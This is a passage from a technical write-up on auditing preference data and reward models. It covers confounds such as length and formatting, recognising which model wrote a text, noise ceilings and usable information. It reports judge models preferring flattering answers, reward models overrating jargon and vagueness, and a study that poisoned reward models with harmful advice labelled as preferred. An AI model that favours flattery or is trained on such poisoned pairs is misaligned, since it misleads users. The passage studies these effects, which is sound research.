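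Much of the 0.14 is chance, because a token that occurs only once always leans entirely to one side. To remove this effect, the study multiplies each token's lean in one set of pairs by its lean in another set and averages the products. The average is 0.0016 for the rarer tokens and 0.0003 for the frequent ones. If every rarer token had the same stable lean, 0.0016 would correspond to a lean of 0.04, or roughly 52 of every 100 occurrences on the chosen side. On data like this, a word-count classifier has to get its accuracy from many leans of about that size.

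Qi and colleagues trained reward models on full responses and on only the first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% of each response, then tested all of them on RewardBench. For models trained on Skywork data, accuracy was 75.85% with full responses, 76.35% with the first 40% and 69.92% with the first 25%.

| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
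| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| SHP | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.1% |

The half-point gain at 40% on Skywork could easily be noise, but accuracy on individual categories changed much more. It fell from 80.7% to 70.4% on RewardBench's ordinary chat questions and rose from 70.4% to 81.0% on its reasoning questions. The large gain on RLHFlow, a mixture of preference data, also comes from the reasoning questions. People wrote the responses in SHP, so the same pattern there suggests that it does not come only from the way language models generate text.

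Qi and colleagues call these early cues "shallow preference signals", but the cues can depend on meaning. In their example, the prompt asks whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. One response starts by naming 9.9 and the other by naming 9.11, so the first sentence shows which is correct, but only to a reader who knows the question. The reward models have access to both the prompt and the word order. Cutting every response to the same proportion also preserves which of the two is longer, so the models can still use length as a cue. The study is good evidence that the start of a response is often enough to rank a pair, but it doesn't show how much of the ranking depends on the words alone and how much on their meaning.

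### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect reward model would disagree with some labels, because annotators disagree with each other. The highest accuracy any predictor could reach is called the noise ceiling. The rate at which two annotators agree is enough to estimate it roughly.

Suppose this rate is 63%, a figure assumed here for illustration. Suppose also that every pair has one usual label, and that both annotators depart from it independently and equally often. If each gives the usual label with probability q, they agree when both give it or both depart from it:

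q² + (1 − q)² = 0.63, so q = ½ (1 + √(2 × 0.63 − 1)) ≈ 0.755.

In 1,000 pairs, both annotators give the usual label about 570 times and both depart from it about 60 times, so they agree on 630. A predictor that always gives the usual label matches one annotator's labels 75.5% of the time. No predictor can do better, because the text gives no sign of when an annotator will depart from the usual label.

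The result depends heavily on the assumptions that all pairs are equally hard and that annotators are equally likely to give the usual label. If everyone agreed on 26% of the pairs and tossed a coin on the other 74%, two annotators would still agree 63% of the time (26 + 37), but the best predictor would also get only 63%. Real datasets presumably mix clear and doubtful pairs, which puts the ceiling somewhere between these values. Differences between annotators raise the ceiling. If one always gives the usual label and the other does so 63% of the time, they agree on 63% of pairs, and the best predictor averages 81.5% over the two.

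There is evidence against the formula's assumption that annotators err at random. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined how consistently people rated items in two datasets of human feedback. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Errors in random directions would mostly have cancelled out. Errors that lean one way are partly predictable, and learning them raises a classifier's measured accuracy. The ceiling therefore limits agreement with the labels, whether or not the labels reflect what people value.

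When a language model provides the labels, the ceiling depends on how often that model would repeat its own verdict. That rate may be much higher than 63%, so the ceiling of 75.5% is no reason to doubt the 85% to 91% on UltraFeedback.

### A reported accuracy of 83%

One result on HH-RLHF is above that ceiling. Oprea and Bâra took an existing reward model that reads the prompt and the response, and fine-tuned it on the dataset, which has 160,800 training pairs and 8,550 test pairs. It ranked 72% of pairs correctly. Accuracy rose to 83% when they also gave the model four numbers for each response: its length, a toxicity score, an indicator for refusals, and its similarity in meaning to the prompt. For comparison, PairRM reached 67.8% and Kirin's corrected evaluator 64.7%.

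The model reads the prompt, and one of the four features depends on it, so the 83% is not an accuracy for the completion alone. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the data, which shows little difference between chosen and rejected texts. Chosen texts average 956 characters and rejected ones 940. The refusal indicator is positive for 72% to 73% of both, which is high enough that it probably also flags texts that aren't refusals. The similarity scores are nearly identical, and toxicity differs mainly in a few extreme cases.

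Adding length alone supposedly raised accuracy from 72% to 75%, but Hauptvogel and colleagues' length rule scored only 52.4% on the same dataset. If length and the text were independent evidence with normally distributed noise, adding a 52.4% rule to a 72% model would raise accuracy to about 72.1%. Under the same assumptions, the length rule would have to be right about 63% of the time to raise accuracy to 75%.

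Oprea and Bâra acknowledge that each feature is weak by itself and attribute the gain to interactions between the features and the text. That is possible, for example if the reward model overrates long responses in some contexts and the length feature corrects this. But all ten models they tried, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, gained between 7 and 11 points, which looks more like a signal in the features themselves. They report no results from a model trained on the four features alone, which would help decide between these explanations. They also don't say whether the best starting model had already been trained on HH-RLHF. Such training could inflate both the 72% and the 83%, though it would not obviously explain the gap. Until someone reproduces the result, 83% is a poor benchmark for how predictable HH-RLHF is.

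### Accuracy as a share of the signal

With a noise ceiling, an auditor can state how much of the predictable signal a classifier recovers. Take invented numbers: a word-count accuracy of 62% and a ceiling of 73%. Guessing gives 50%, so the classifier recovers

(62 − 50) / (73 − 50) = 12/23, or about 52%

of the signal above chance.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* computes a similar share for 42 prediction tasks, such as which stories win upvotes or which papers a conference accepts. It trains three kinds of model. The first uses only measurements that a program can make, such as text length or whether code passes its tests. The second adds scores that a language model assigns under written criteria, such as "every inference warranted" for a proof. The third is a language model that learns from the texts themselves and can also use the scores.

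The paper measures each model by its AUC, the probability that a randomly picked preferred text scores above a randomly picked non-preferred one. As with pairwise accuracy, guessing gives 0.5. For upvotes on stories in the Reddit forum WritingPrompts, the second model reached 0.665 and the third 0.792. The written criteria and programs together therefore recover 57% of the third model's gain over guessing (0.165 / 0.292). The paper calls the remaining 43% the articulability gap. This gap may reflect tacit knowledge, which people share but can't put into words, although the paper doesn't claim to have established that.

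By this measure, programs and written criteria together recover at least 85% of the signal in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. Individual tasks vary more, with up to 26% of the signal left unrecovered in mathematics and 28% in coding. Programs alone recover between 13% and 80%. In mathematics, programs that check correctness barely predict which answer the person asking will accept (AUC at most 0.55), while written criteria, such as whether the argument is brief and clear, reach 0.65 to 0.66.

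None of these shares comes from word counts alone. A program that runs a test suite uses far more than words, and the texts are patents, jokes and news stories instead of chat replies. The shares also depend on the denominator. When the paper corrects for up to 70 spurious variables, the full model's AUC on the WritingPrompts task falls from 0.79 towards about 0.73. Using 0.73 instead of 0.792, with nothing else changed, would raise the criteria's share from 57% to 72%.

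A word-count share has the same weakness, because the classifier can rank a pair correctly when the words merely accompany what the annotators cared about. For example, annotators may have rejected a completion because it left the question unanswered, while the classifier got the pair right because of the word "sorry". The 52% in the invented example therefore doesn't mean that half of the preferences are about words.

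Shares for different predictors can also overlap, so another predictor's share can exceed 48% even when the share for words is 52%. Suppose a second predictor uses only how well each completion fits the prompt and reaches 66% accuracy on the same data. Its share is 16/23, or 70%, and the two shares add up to 122% because both predictors rank many of the same pairs correctly.

The share also depends on whether it is calculated from accuracy or from bits, which measure how much uncertainty a prediction removes. If a predictor is equally sure of every pair, an accuracy of 62% removes about 0.042 bits per pair and an accuracy of 73% removes about 0.158, so the share is 26% instead of the 52% calculated from accuracy. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* repeated its analysis in bits and found that tasks kept much the same order (the two rankings had a correlation of 0.93).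 Comparing shares across datasets is therefore safer than interpreting the size of any one share, provided that the auditor fits the same classifier and estimates the ceiling the same way each time.

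## Finding out what the predictive words stand for

A word such as "steps" can predict the label for several reasons. Raters may like clear instructions, longer completions may contain the word more often, or one of the models may use it a lot. An auditor can use the classifier's weights to decide which explanations to consider, but has to compare completions that differ in only one respect to choose between them.

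### Reading the weights

In a bag-of-words classifier, w · d is the logarithm of the odds that the first completion wins. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4. One more occurrence of a token in the first completion multiplies the odds by the exponential of the token's weight. With the weights from the earlier example, an extra "steps" (+0.8) multiplies the odds by about 2.2 and an extra "sorry" (−1.2) multiplies them by about 0.3, if all other counts stay the same.

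Sorting tokens by weight tends to put rare words at the top. A better ranking uses the average size of wⱼdⱼ over the held-out pairs, which is how many points the token moves the score on average. Suppose "sorry" has a weight of 1.2, and its count differs by one in 3% of pairs and is equal in the rest. Its average contribution is 1.2 × 0.03 = 0.036 points. If the comma has a weight of 0.02 but its count differs by 8 on average, it contributes 0.02 × 8 = 0.16 points, over four times as much.

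Words that occur together share the credit, because the penalty spreads weight across them. "Let", "me", "help" and "step" may each have a modest weight even if the phrase they form is a strong cue. It therefore helps to sort the tokens into groups and add up each group's contribution:

w · d = Σ_G (Σ_{j in G} wⱼ dⱼ).

The inner sum is what group G contributes to one pair. Setting a group's weights to zero and measuring accuracy again shows how much the fitted classifier's accuracy depends on that group. Refitting the classifier without those tokens shows how much of the lost accuracy it can recover from other words.

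For chat data, reasonable starting groups are length (common words and punctuation), formatting (asterisks, number signs, line breaks), refusals and hedges ("sorry", "cannot", "might"), topic words, and phrases that particular models use often. A token can belong to more than one group. "Right" may come from "right angle" or from "you're right", so the auditor should read a few dozen pairs in which the token contributed most before assigning it. Refitting on resampled prompts also helps, because the auditor can ignore any word whose weight keeps changing sign.

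### Odds ratios on RewardBench 2

Some surface patterns, such as having more than three bullet points, don't correspond to any single token. *UNMASK* searches for such patterns. A language model reads batches of examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a line of code that is true or false for any text. *UNMASK* keeps a pattern that is associated with a label, after a correction for testing many patterns, if the association recurs in held-out examples.

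The odds ratio measures the strength of an association. It is the odds of the label among texts with the pattern divided by the odds among texts without it, so a ratio of 1 means no association. In the Safety subset of RewardBench 2, the successor to the RewardBench test, 89% of the responses with an apologetic word are chosen, so their odds of being chosen are 8.1. The reported odds ratio of 25.5 implies odds of about 0.32 for the other responses, which means about 24% of them are chosen.

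| Subset | Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Share with that label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Prompt about personal information and a refusal phrase | chosen | 161 | 100% |
| Safety | Apologetic word ("sorry", "apologies") | chosen | 25.5 | 89% |
| Focus | More than 300 words | rejected | 6.39 | 82% |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | rejected | 6.11 | 81% |
| Math | "step by step" | chosen | 3.75 | 50% |
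| Factuality | Section headers | chosen | 2.83 | 47% |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | rejected | 2.00 | 84% |
| Precise IF | None of 95 candidates | – | – | – |

The last column is easy to misread because a reward model usually has to pick the best of four responses in RewardBench 2, so far more responses are rejected than chosen. Half of the responses containing "step by step" are chosen, while the odds ratio implies that only 21% of those without it are. In Ties, the 84% rejection rate is less striking because about 72% of the other responses are also rejected.

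The main text of *UNMASK* attributes the odds ratio of 161 to apologetic refusals, but in the full list of features it belongs to a refusal phrase combined with a prompt about personal information. A bag-of-words classifier can't represent that combination, because it depends on the prompt. The apologetic words alone have a ratio of only 25.5. The exact value of 161 also means little. If every response with the pattern is chosen, the odds ratio is infinite, so the finite value probably comes from a standard adjustment for empty cells, and a single counterexample could change it a lot.

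Longer responses in Ties and Focus are more often rejected, so a reward model that favoured length would lose accuracy on both subsets. *UNMASK* presents the length result in Ties as an example of reward models' known tendency to favour long responses, but the result is in the opposite direction.

The lack of significant patterns in Precise IF, the instruction-following subset mentioned earlier, is only weak evidence that none exist, because moderate associations can go undetected in a small subset. *UNMASK* did not test any reward model on RewardBench 2, so all these figures describe the benchmark's labels and not any model's behaviour.

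### Matching, stratifying and control variables

Three common methods separate a feature from other properties that accompany it, such as length. Matching keeps only the pairs whose two completions are alike in the other property. Stratifying groups the pairs by that property and measures the feature's association within each group. Adding the property to the regression as a control variable makes the feature's weight reflect only what the control doesn't explain.

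Take an invented dataset with 1,000 pairs in which exactly one completion contains a list. The completion with the list wins 620 times, which suggests that raters like lists. Stratifying by length gives a different picture:

| | Pairs | List wins | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list completion is longer | 800 | 560 | 70% |
| The list completion is shorter | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 620 | 62% |

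The longer completion wins 70% of the time whether or not it has the list. A regression with one column for having the list and one for being longer would give the list a weight of 0 and length a weight of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Completions with the list won more often overall only because they were usually longer.

**Length** typically appears as small weights with the same sign on many common words and punctuation marks, because their counts partly reflect the amount of text. It can predict the label because a longer answer covers more, because raters take length as a sign of effort, or because the stronger model writes more. The most direct check is to keep only pairs whose lengths differ by less than, say, 5% and refit the classifier. Any remaining accuracy above chance needs another explanation. The matched pairs may be unusual, so the auditor should compare the refitted classifier's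 accuracy with the original classifier's accuracy on the same pairs.

**Formatting** may predict the label because lists are easy to scan, or because the models that raters prefer use more of them. Whether it predicts chosen or rejected responses can depend on the task. In the table of odds ratios, section headers are associated with chosen responses in Factuality, and bullet points with rejected ones in Focus. A classifier fitted to both kinds of task could give formatting a weight near zero even though it predicts the label in each, so the auditor should stratify by task. The auditor can also delete all the markup and refit, but words such as "first" and "finally" may still indicate where a list was.

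The weights on words that signal **refusals and hedges** depend heavily on the mix of prompts. Raters tend to reward "I can't help with that" after a request for someone's home address and penalize it after a request for a recipe. The weight on "sorry" in a pooled dataset therefore partly reflects how many harmful requests the dataset contains. Fitting separate weights for harmful and harmless requests distinguishes the two cases. If the weights have opposite signs, the word stands for a decision to refuse, which was right for only some of the prompts.

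**Topic words** mostly cancel, since both completions answer the same prompt. The ones that remain often come from the answer itself. In Ties, the names of the Harry Potter houses have an odds ratio of 3.6 for the chosen label, which *UNMASK* calls annotation noise. A simpler explanation is that some prompt asks for the name of a house and the names are correct answers. Holding out whole topics helps, since a weight learned from one question about Hogwarts will be useless on other topics. Adding a control column for the prompt's topic would not help, because its value is the same for both completions and therefore cancels.

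All three methods can also remove too much. An answer with a necessary safety warning is longer because of the warning. Comparing it only with answers of equal length does not measure the value of adding the warning, because those answers have other content in its place.

### Checking balance before training

Developers who build their own preference pairs can check them for surface differences before training a reward model on them. Puri and Prakash (2026) give an example of such a check in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, though they don't say when they ran it. They fine-tuned reward models on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice with the harmful answer labelled as chosen. One of the models then preferred harmful advice in 86% to 97% of pairs from other domains, up from 0%. To attribute this change to harmful content, they needed pairs whose answers didn't also differ in length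 or caution.

They had a language model write the harmful and the sound answers in separate passes so that it would not write them as a contrasting pair. They set the length and the amount of hedging for each batch independently of the label. They also told the model not to write "see a doctor" in the sound answers when it could safely answer directly, because the phrase would have revealed the label. As a control, they built pairs of sound medical answers in which the more polite answer is the chosen one.

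| Training set | Tokens, chosen | Tokens, rejected | Hedges, chosen | Hedges, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice | 221.4 | 235.1 | 5.76 | 5.85 |
| Harmful financial advice | 201.8 | 222.7 | 4.40 | 4.53 |
| Politeness control | 138.5 | 107.2 | 6.05 | 4.43 |

The harmful sets are fairly well balanced, and the small differences favour the rejected side. In the control set, which is not well balanced, the chosen answers are 29% longer than the rejected ones and contain 37% more hedges. 41% of the chosen answers contain an exclamation mark, and none of the rejected ones do.

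The imbalance seems to have affected the reward model trained on the control set. On separate test pairs, the correlation between its score margins and the difference in hedges was 0.26, up from 0.07 before training. The harmful answers in these pairs contain more hedges than the sound ones, and Puri and Prakash suggest that this may explain why the control model preferred harmful advice in 9.5% of them.

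A table like this covers only the features somebody thought to count. Puri and Prakash point out that the harmful answers are also more reassuring than the sound ones, and neither length nor hedging measures that. A word-count classifier fitted to the same pairs would use all the words at once. But it would have some accuracy even if the answers didn't differ in style, because telling someone to wait requires different words from telling them to call a doctor. The auditor would still have to read the weights to see whether the classifier relied on the advice or on its style.

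### Recognising which model wrote the text

If one model wrote most of the chosen completions, a classifier can predict the label by recognising that model's writing. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured how recognisable five chat models are (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3). The researchers gave all five the same prompts and fine-tuned a neural network on 10,000 responses from each to identify which model wrote a response. It was right for 97.1% of held-out responses, compared with 20% for guessing. When the task was to tell only two of the models apart, accuracy was at least 97.2% for every pair.

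The network had access to word order, so these accuracies don't measure how well word counts alone predict preferences. But when Sun and colleagues shuffled the words in each response, accuracy fell only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the choice of words. The near-perfect TF-IDF classifier of Yang and colleagues, described earlier, is more direct evidence of this.

Removing obvious differences, such as length and formatting, does little to hide which model wrote a response. A classifier choosing among four smaller models was 96.3% accurate on ordinary responses, 93.0% when the prompts limited responses to one paragraph of at most 100 words, and 91.4% when they asked for plain text. Accuracy also stayed above 90% after another language model paraphrased or translated the responses. An auditor who has matched pairs on length and formatting therefore can't assume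 that this removed the models' styles.

Related models are harder to tell apart. The network identified which of four sizes of Qwen2.5 had written a response 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When one model wrote responses using two different sampling methods, the network identified the method at most 59.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So pairs of completions from one model contain much less information about their origin, but may contain a little if the builders used different sampling settings for the chosen and rejected responses.

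To see how recognition turns into accuracy on preferences, suppose every pair contrasts a stronger and a weaker model. Let p be the share of pairs in which raters chose the stronger model's completion, and let a be the probability that the classifier correctly recognises which completion that is. If it always favours the one it believes is the stronger model's, and recognises both kinds of pairs equally well, its pairwise accuracy is

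p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a).

With p = 0.8 and a = 0.97, this is 0.776 + 0.006, or about 78%. The classifier has learned only which model usually wins, not what makes one answer better than another. In the dataset that Huang and Goyal examined, the stronger model wrote every chosen response, so p is 1 and recognizing the model would be enough to reach 97%.

Splitting the held-out pairs by which model won reveals such a classifier. In the example, it ranks 97% of pairs correctly when the stronger model won but only 3% when the weaker model won. A classifier that had learned about quality should do better than chance on both groups, or at least not do so badly when the weaker model won.

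The auditor can also control for which model wrote each completion. The score becomes w · n(y) + θₘ, where θₘ is a constant for model m, like a chess rating. This adds one column per model to the difference vector, with +1 for the model that wrote the chosen completion and −1 for the one that wrote the rejected completion. If adding word counts to these columns barely improves accuracy, the words were predictive mostly because they indicated which model wrote the completion.

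This control fails when one model wrote every chosen completion. The author columns then predict every label, and we can't tell from the data whether the words matter for any reason other than identifying the author. The only remedy is to collect different pairs, such as pairs in which one model wrote both completions. A reward model trained on the original pairs can learn the same cue as the classifier.

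### Five features that models overrate

Controls can rule out a particular explanation, but the completions in a natural dataset differ in many ways at once. A more direct test is to edit one feature of a text and ask people and reward models to compare the two versions. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

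For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to each one to have more of that feature. In one example, a sentence about healthy blood pressure becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". They then had the edited answer rewritten to undo the change, and compared the edited answer with this second rewrite instead of the original. Rewriting can introduce other changes, so they wanted both answers to have been rewritten. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

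Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models trained on the Skywork preference data, along with three language models used as judges. They measured how often each model preferred the edited answer, which they call skew, and how often its choice differed from the human majority, which they call miscalibration. Across all five features, models and people disagreed on 39.4% of pairs. For the reward models, disagreement exceeded 50% on jargon and vagueness, which is worse than chance.

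Models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time, the most extreme preference reported, but people liked it about as much, and the reward models disagreed with people on only about 13% of pairs. In the sycophancy comparison, the judge models preferred the flattering answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about half and the reward models preferred it slightly less often than people did.

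Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the same features in 2,500 examples of the Skywork training data. When only one response was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. On the edited pairs, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. On average, the model favoured features that people slightly disliked. This difference in direction matters more than the paper's summary that the features were nearly three times more predictive of the model's choices.

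They conclude that reward models may amplify small imbalances in the data. The jargon result fits this, since a skew of 54.4% seems too small to explain such a strong preference. But the language models the reward models were built on may also have favoured technical prose before they saw any preference data. Training the same reward model on pairs balanced for jargon would help tell these explanations apart.

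To reduce the preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues made new training pairs from existing ones in which neither response had the feature. They used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected response and kept the original chosen response as the winner. They then fine-tuned the reward models on a mix of these pairs and ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
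|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between models and people in how often they preferred the edited answer fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Nearly all the improvement came from vagueness and jargon. Results for structure and sycophancy got worse because the reward models had not overrated these features to begin with, and the new pairs always put the feature in the rejected answer, which trains a model to score it lower whether or not people mind it. With only 100 judged pairs per feature, changes of three or four points could also easily be due to chance.

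### Legitimate signals and artefacts

Some predictive words reflect real differences in quality, and a reward model that ignored all of them would be worse. A gratuitous slur makes a reply worse under almost any prompt, clear steps improve most instructions, and a refusal is the right answer to many harmful requests.

The strength of an association doesn't show whether it is legitimate. *UNMASK* also searched CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, and found that both insults and mentions of race or religion predicted the toxic label. Insults such as "idiot" help make a comment toxic, but a mention of Muslims does not. Yet both passed the same statistical tests, and a trained classifier relied on them. When edits removed the insults, the classifier's probability for the toxic label fell by 67 percentage points. When edits removed patterns containing names of identity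 groups, it fell by 43 to 52 points. These figures are upper limits on each pattern's effect, because the edits often removed several patterns at once.

*UNMASK* proposes testing the trained classifier by removing the predictive words from a text, while preserving its correct label, and checking whether the prediction changes. For film reviews, the prediction hardly changed, and none of the 13 patterns tested had a significant effect when removed, even though words such as "superb" and "terrible" were strongly associated with the label. *UNMASK* explains that such words express the very sentiment the label records. In the MultiNLI inference data, removing negation from the hypothesis lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 7.9 points even though the correct answer was unchanged, a sign that the classifier was relying on an artefact.

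A prediction that doesn't change is weaker evidence, however. Another MultiNLI pattern pairs "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. It has an odds ratio of 10.0, the highest in that dataset, but removing it had no significant effect on either of the two classifiers tested. The pattern is still an artefact of the data. These classifiers may not have learned it, or the 27 edited examples may have been too few to show an effect. The test measures whether a particular model relies on a feature, but it can't show whether the model should.

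The best evidence of whether people really prefer a feature is what they choose when only that feature changes. By that standard, the results of Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people do prefer structure, at least for short questions, but not jargon or vagueness. Consistency across tasks and source models adds some support. If "steps" keeps a positive weight when one model wrote both completions, the word is less likely to be just a marker of which model wrote the text. If it does so for recipes as well as software questions, its weight is less likely to come from one kind of prompt. But consistency alone is not enough, because raters can share a bad habit across all of these conditions.

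A feature can also be partly legitimate. Suppose completions with a list have an odds ratio of 3 in the dataset. When people compare two versions of the same answer, however, they choose the one with the list 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5. On the classifier's logarithmic scale, log 1.5 / log 3 is about 0.37, so roughly a third of the association reflects a liking for lists and the rest comes from whatever else tends to accompany them.

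## Testing whether a preference depends on the prompt

Explaining every weight in a word-count classifier doesn't show how much the annotators' choices depended on the prompt. Adding the prompt's words to the classifier doesn't help, because both completions share the same prompt and its word counts cancel. Comparing predictors given increasing amounts of each pair provides a rough answer. A firmer test is to keep the two completions fixed and change the prompt so that the worse completion becomes the better one.

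### A ladder of predictors

Train three predictors on the same pairs and test them on the same held-out pairs. The lowest is the bag-of-words classifier. Above it is a neural network that reads the completions in their original word order, without the prompt, and at the top is the same kind of network with the prompt included. Some invented results:

| Predictor | Accuracy | Average loss | Usable information |
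|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 60% | 0.665 | 0.041 bits |
| Completion-only network | 64% | 0.645 | 0.069 bits |
| Prompt and completion | 70% | 0.600 | 0.134 bits |

The completion-only network scores four points higher than the linear word-count classifier. Some of this gain may come from word order and coherence, but the network can also combine words in ways the classifier can't, for example by penalising "sorry" only when "cannot" also occurs. To separate the two effects, the auditor can train another copy of the network on completions with their words shuffled. This copy's lead over the classifier comes from combining words, and the rest of the four points comes from word order and coherence.

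The full model's extra six points come from the prompt, as long as the two networks are otherwise alike. Both should start from the same pretrained model and be trained the same way, except that the completion-only model gets an empty string in place of each prompt. Training a single model with prompts and deleting them only at test time would probably understate how well preferences can be predicted from completions alone, because that model never had to judge completions without prompts.

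Both networks rank the same test pairs, so only the pairs on which they disagree affect the accuracy gap. If they disagree on 200 of 1,000 pairs and the full model is right on 130 of those, the gap is (130 − 70) / 1,000, or 6 points, with a standard error of about 1.4 points.

### Usable information

Accuracy doesn't measure how confident a predictor was. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) presents a measure that takes confidence into account, called usable information. It is the amount of information about a label that a given class of model can extract from an input. Encrypting a text, for instance, removes none of its information in the ordinary sense, but leaves hardly any that a language model can use.

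Let V be the class of models, such as all linear classifiers on word counts, or one network with every possible setting of its parameters. Write f[X](Y) for the probability that model f assigns to the correct label Y after seeing input X, and ∅ for an empty input. Then

H_V(Y) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[∅](Y) that any f in V can reach,

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[X](Y) that any f in V can reach,

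I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

The last line defines the usable information as the drop in uncertainty when the model receives the input. In practice, the auditor trains a model and uses its average loss on held-out pairs to estimate H_V(Y | X).

For preference pairs the formula becomes simple. If the two completions appear in random order, a model with no input can only give each a probability of one half, so H_V(Y) is exactly 1 bit. The Bradley–Terry loss is the same quantity as H_V(Y | X) in natural logarithms. With an average held-out loss of L, the usable information is therefore

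1 − L / log 2.

For the word-count classifier in the table, this is 1 − 0.665/0.693, or 0.041 bits.

The value of the prompt is the extra information it provides once the model already has the completions:

I_V(prompt → Y | completions) = H_V(Y | completions) − H_V(Y | completions and prompt).

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) proposed this way of measuring what an input adds to a baseline. In the example, the prompt adds 0.134 − 0.069 = 0.065 bits, nearly half of the information the full model extracts, although it accounts for only 6 of the 20 points of accuracy above guessing. On its own, the prompt contains no usable information about which completion won.

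Results on the SNLI inference data show why word order and the prompt need separate tests. Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, on several versions of the input. Averaged over the three labels, the full input gave 1.19 bits, and shuffling its tokens reduced this to 1.11. The hypothesis alone gave 0.57, and the premise alone gave almost nothing. Word order therefore added less than 0.1 bits, while adding the premise to the hypothesis contributed about 0.6. A network can rely heavily on the relation between two texts while hardly using word order.

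The measure also works for single pairs. If the completion-only network gave the actual label a probability of 0.30 and the full model gave it 0.90, the prompt added log₂(0.90/0.30), or about 1.6 bits. Reading the pairs with the largest values quickly shows what kind of prompt-dependence a dataset contains. The pairs with the lowest values are also worth reading, since Ethayarajh and colleagues found mislabelled examples among those on which BERT did worst relative to having no input.

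Estimates in bits are more sensitive to overfitting than accuracy is. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four models on SNLI, usable information was at its lowest for all four after ten passes through the training data, because the models had become less sure of the correct labels. Accuracy had fallen only slightly. The auditor should use a separate set of pairs to decide when to stop training each network.

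### Where the ladder misleads

Words can predict a relational preference if the two happen to be correlated in the dataset. Suppose every prompt asks for either a detailed explanation or a one-word answer, and annotators always pick the completion that complies. If 90% of the prompts ask for detail, a rule that picks the longer completion is 90% accurate, and the full model, which also uses the prompt, is 100% accurate. The prompt adds only ten points of accuracy even though it determines every label. Its contribution is clearer in bits. A prediction that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time provides 0.53 of the one bit in each label, and the prompt provides the other 0.47. If the prompts were split evenly between the two kinds, the length rule would be 50% accurate.

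A network that sees only the completion may also be able to guess the prompt. If a completion begins "Here is a one-sentence summary" and three long sentences follow, the network can give it a lower score without having seen the instruction. The gain from adding the prompt is therefore better read as a minimum for how much the preference depends on the prompt.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) is a benchmark in which the better response is the one that meets a particular user's requirements. To check whether style alone reveals the better response, it includes a logistic regression on the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", which carry almost no content. The classifier scored 0.650, 0.645 and 0.614 in the three domains, and the paper concludes that style alone can't reliably separate chosen from rejected responses. That seems too reassuring, because guessing would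 score 0.5 if chosen and rejected responses are equally common, so even function words partly predict a label that is supposed to depend on the user.

If word counts predict 53% of the labels correctly and the full model predicts 55%, the labels may be close to random, or they may depend on the prompt in a way that neither predictor has learned. A high noise ceiling rules out noise as the main explanation.

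A low ceiling is harder to interpret. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) point out that annotators sometimes agree on only about 65% of pairs, and argue that missing context is one reason. The better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor. If the prompt doesn't say, annotators make different assumptions, and their labels look like noise even though each follows from what the annotator assumed. Relabelling a sample with the context added would show how much of the disagreement came from missing context.

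### Mirrored pairs

Both problems arise because a dataset has only the prompts that its builders happened to collect. Mirrored pairs avoid this. A mirrored pair consists of two prompts that share the same two completions, with a different completion preferred under each prompt. For example, the question "Why is the sky blue?" could be answered with "Scattering" or with a paragraph on how air scatters blue light more than red. The first answer is better if the prompt adds "answer in one word", and the second is better if it adds "explain in detail".

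Any score that ignores the prompt gets exactly 50% on such pairs, because each completion gets the same score under both prompts. If A scores higher than B, the ranking is correct under the one-word prompt and wrong under the other. If B scores higher, the reverse is true. If they tie, each comparison counts as half right.

Confidence doesn't help either. The Bradley–Terry losses for the two comparisons add up to

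−log σ(Δ) − log σ(−Δ) = −log [σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ))].

The product p(1 − p) is at most ¼, so the sum is at least log 4 and the average is at least log 2, or about 0.693. The average equals log 2 only when Δ = 0. If A leads by two points, the average is 1.13. Usable information, measured as 1 − L / log 2, is therefore never above zero.

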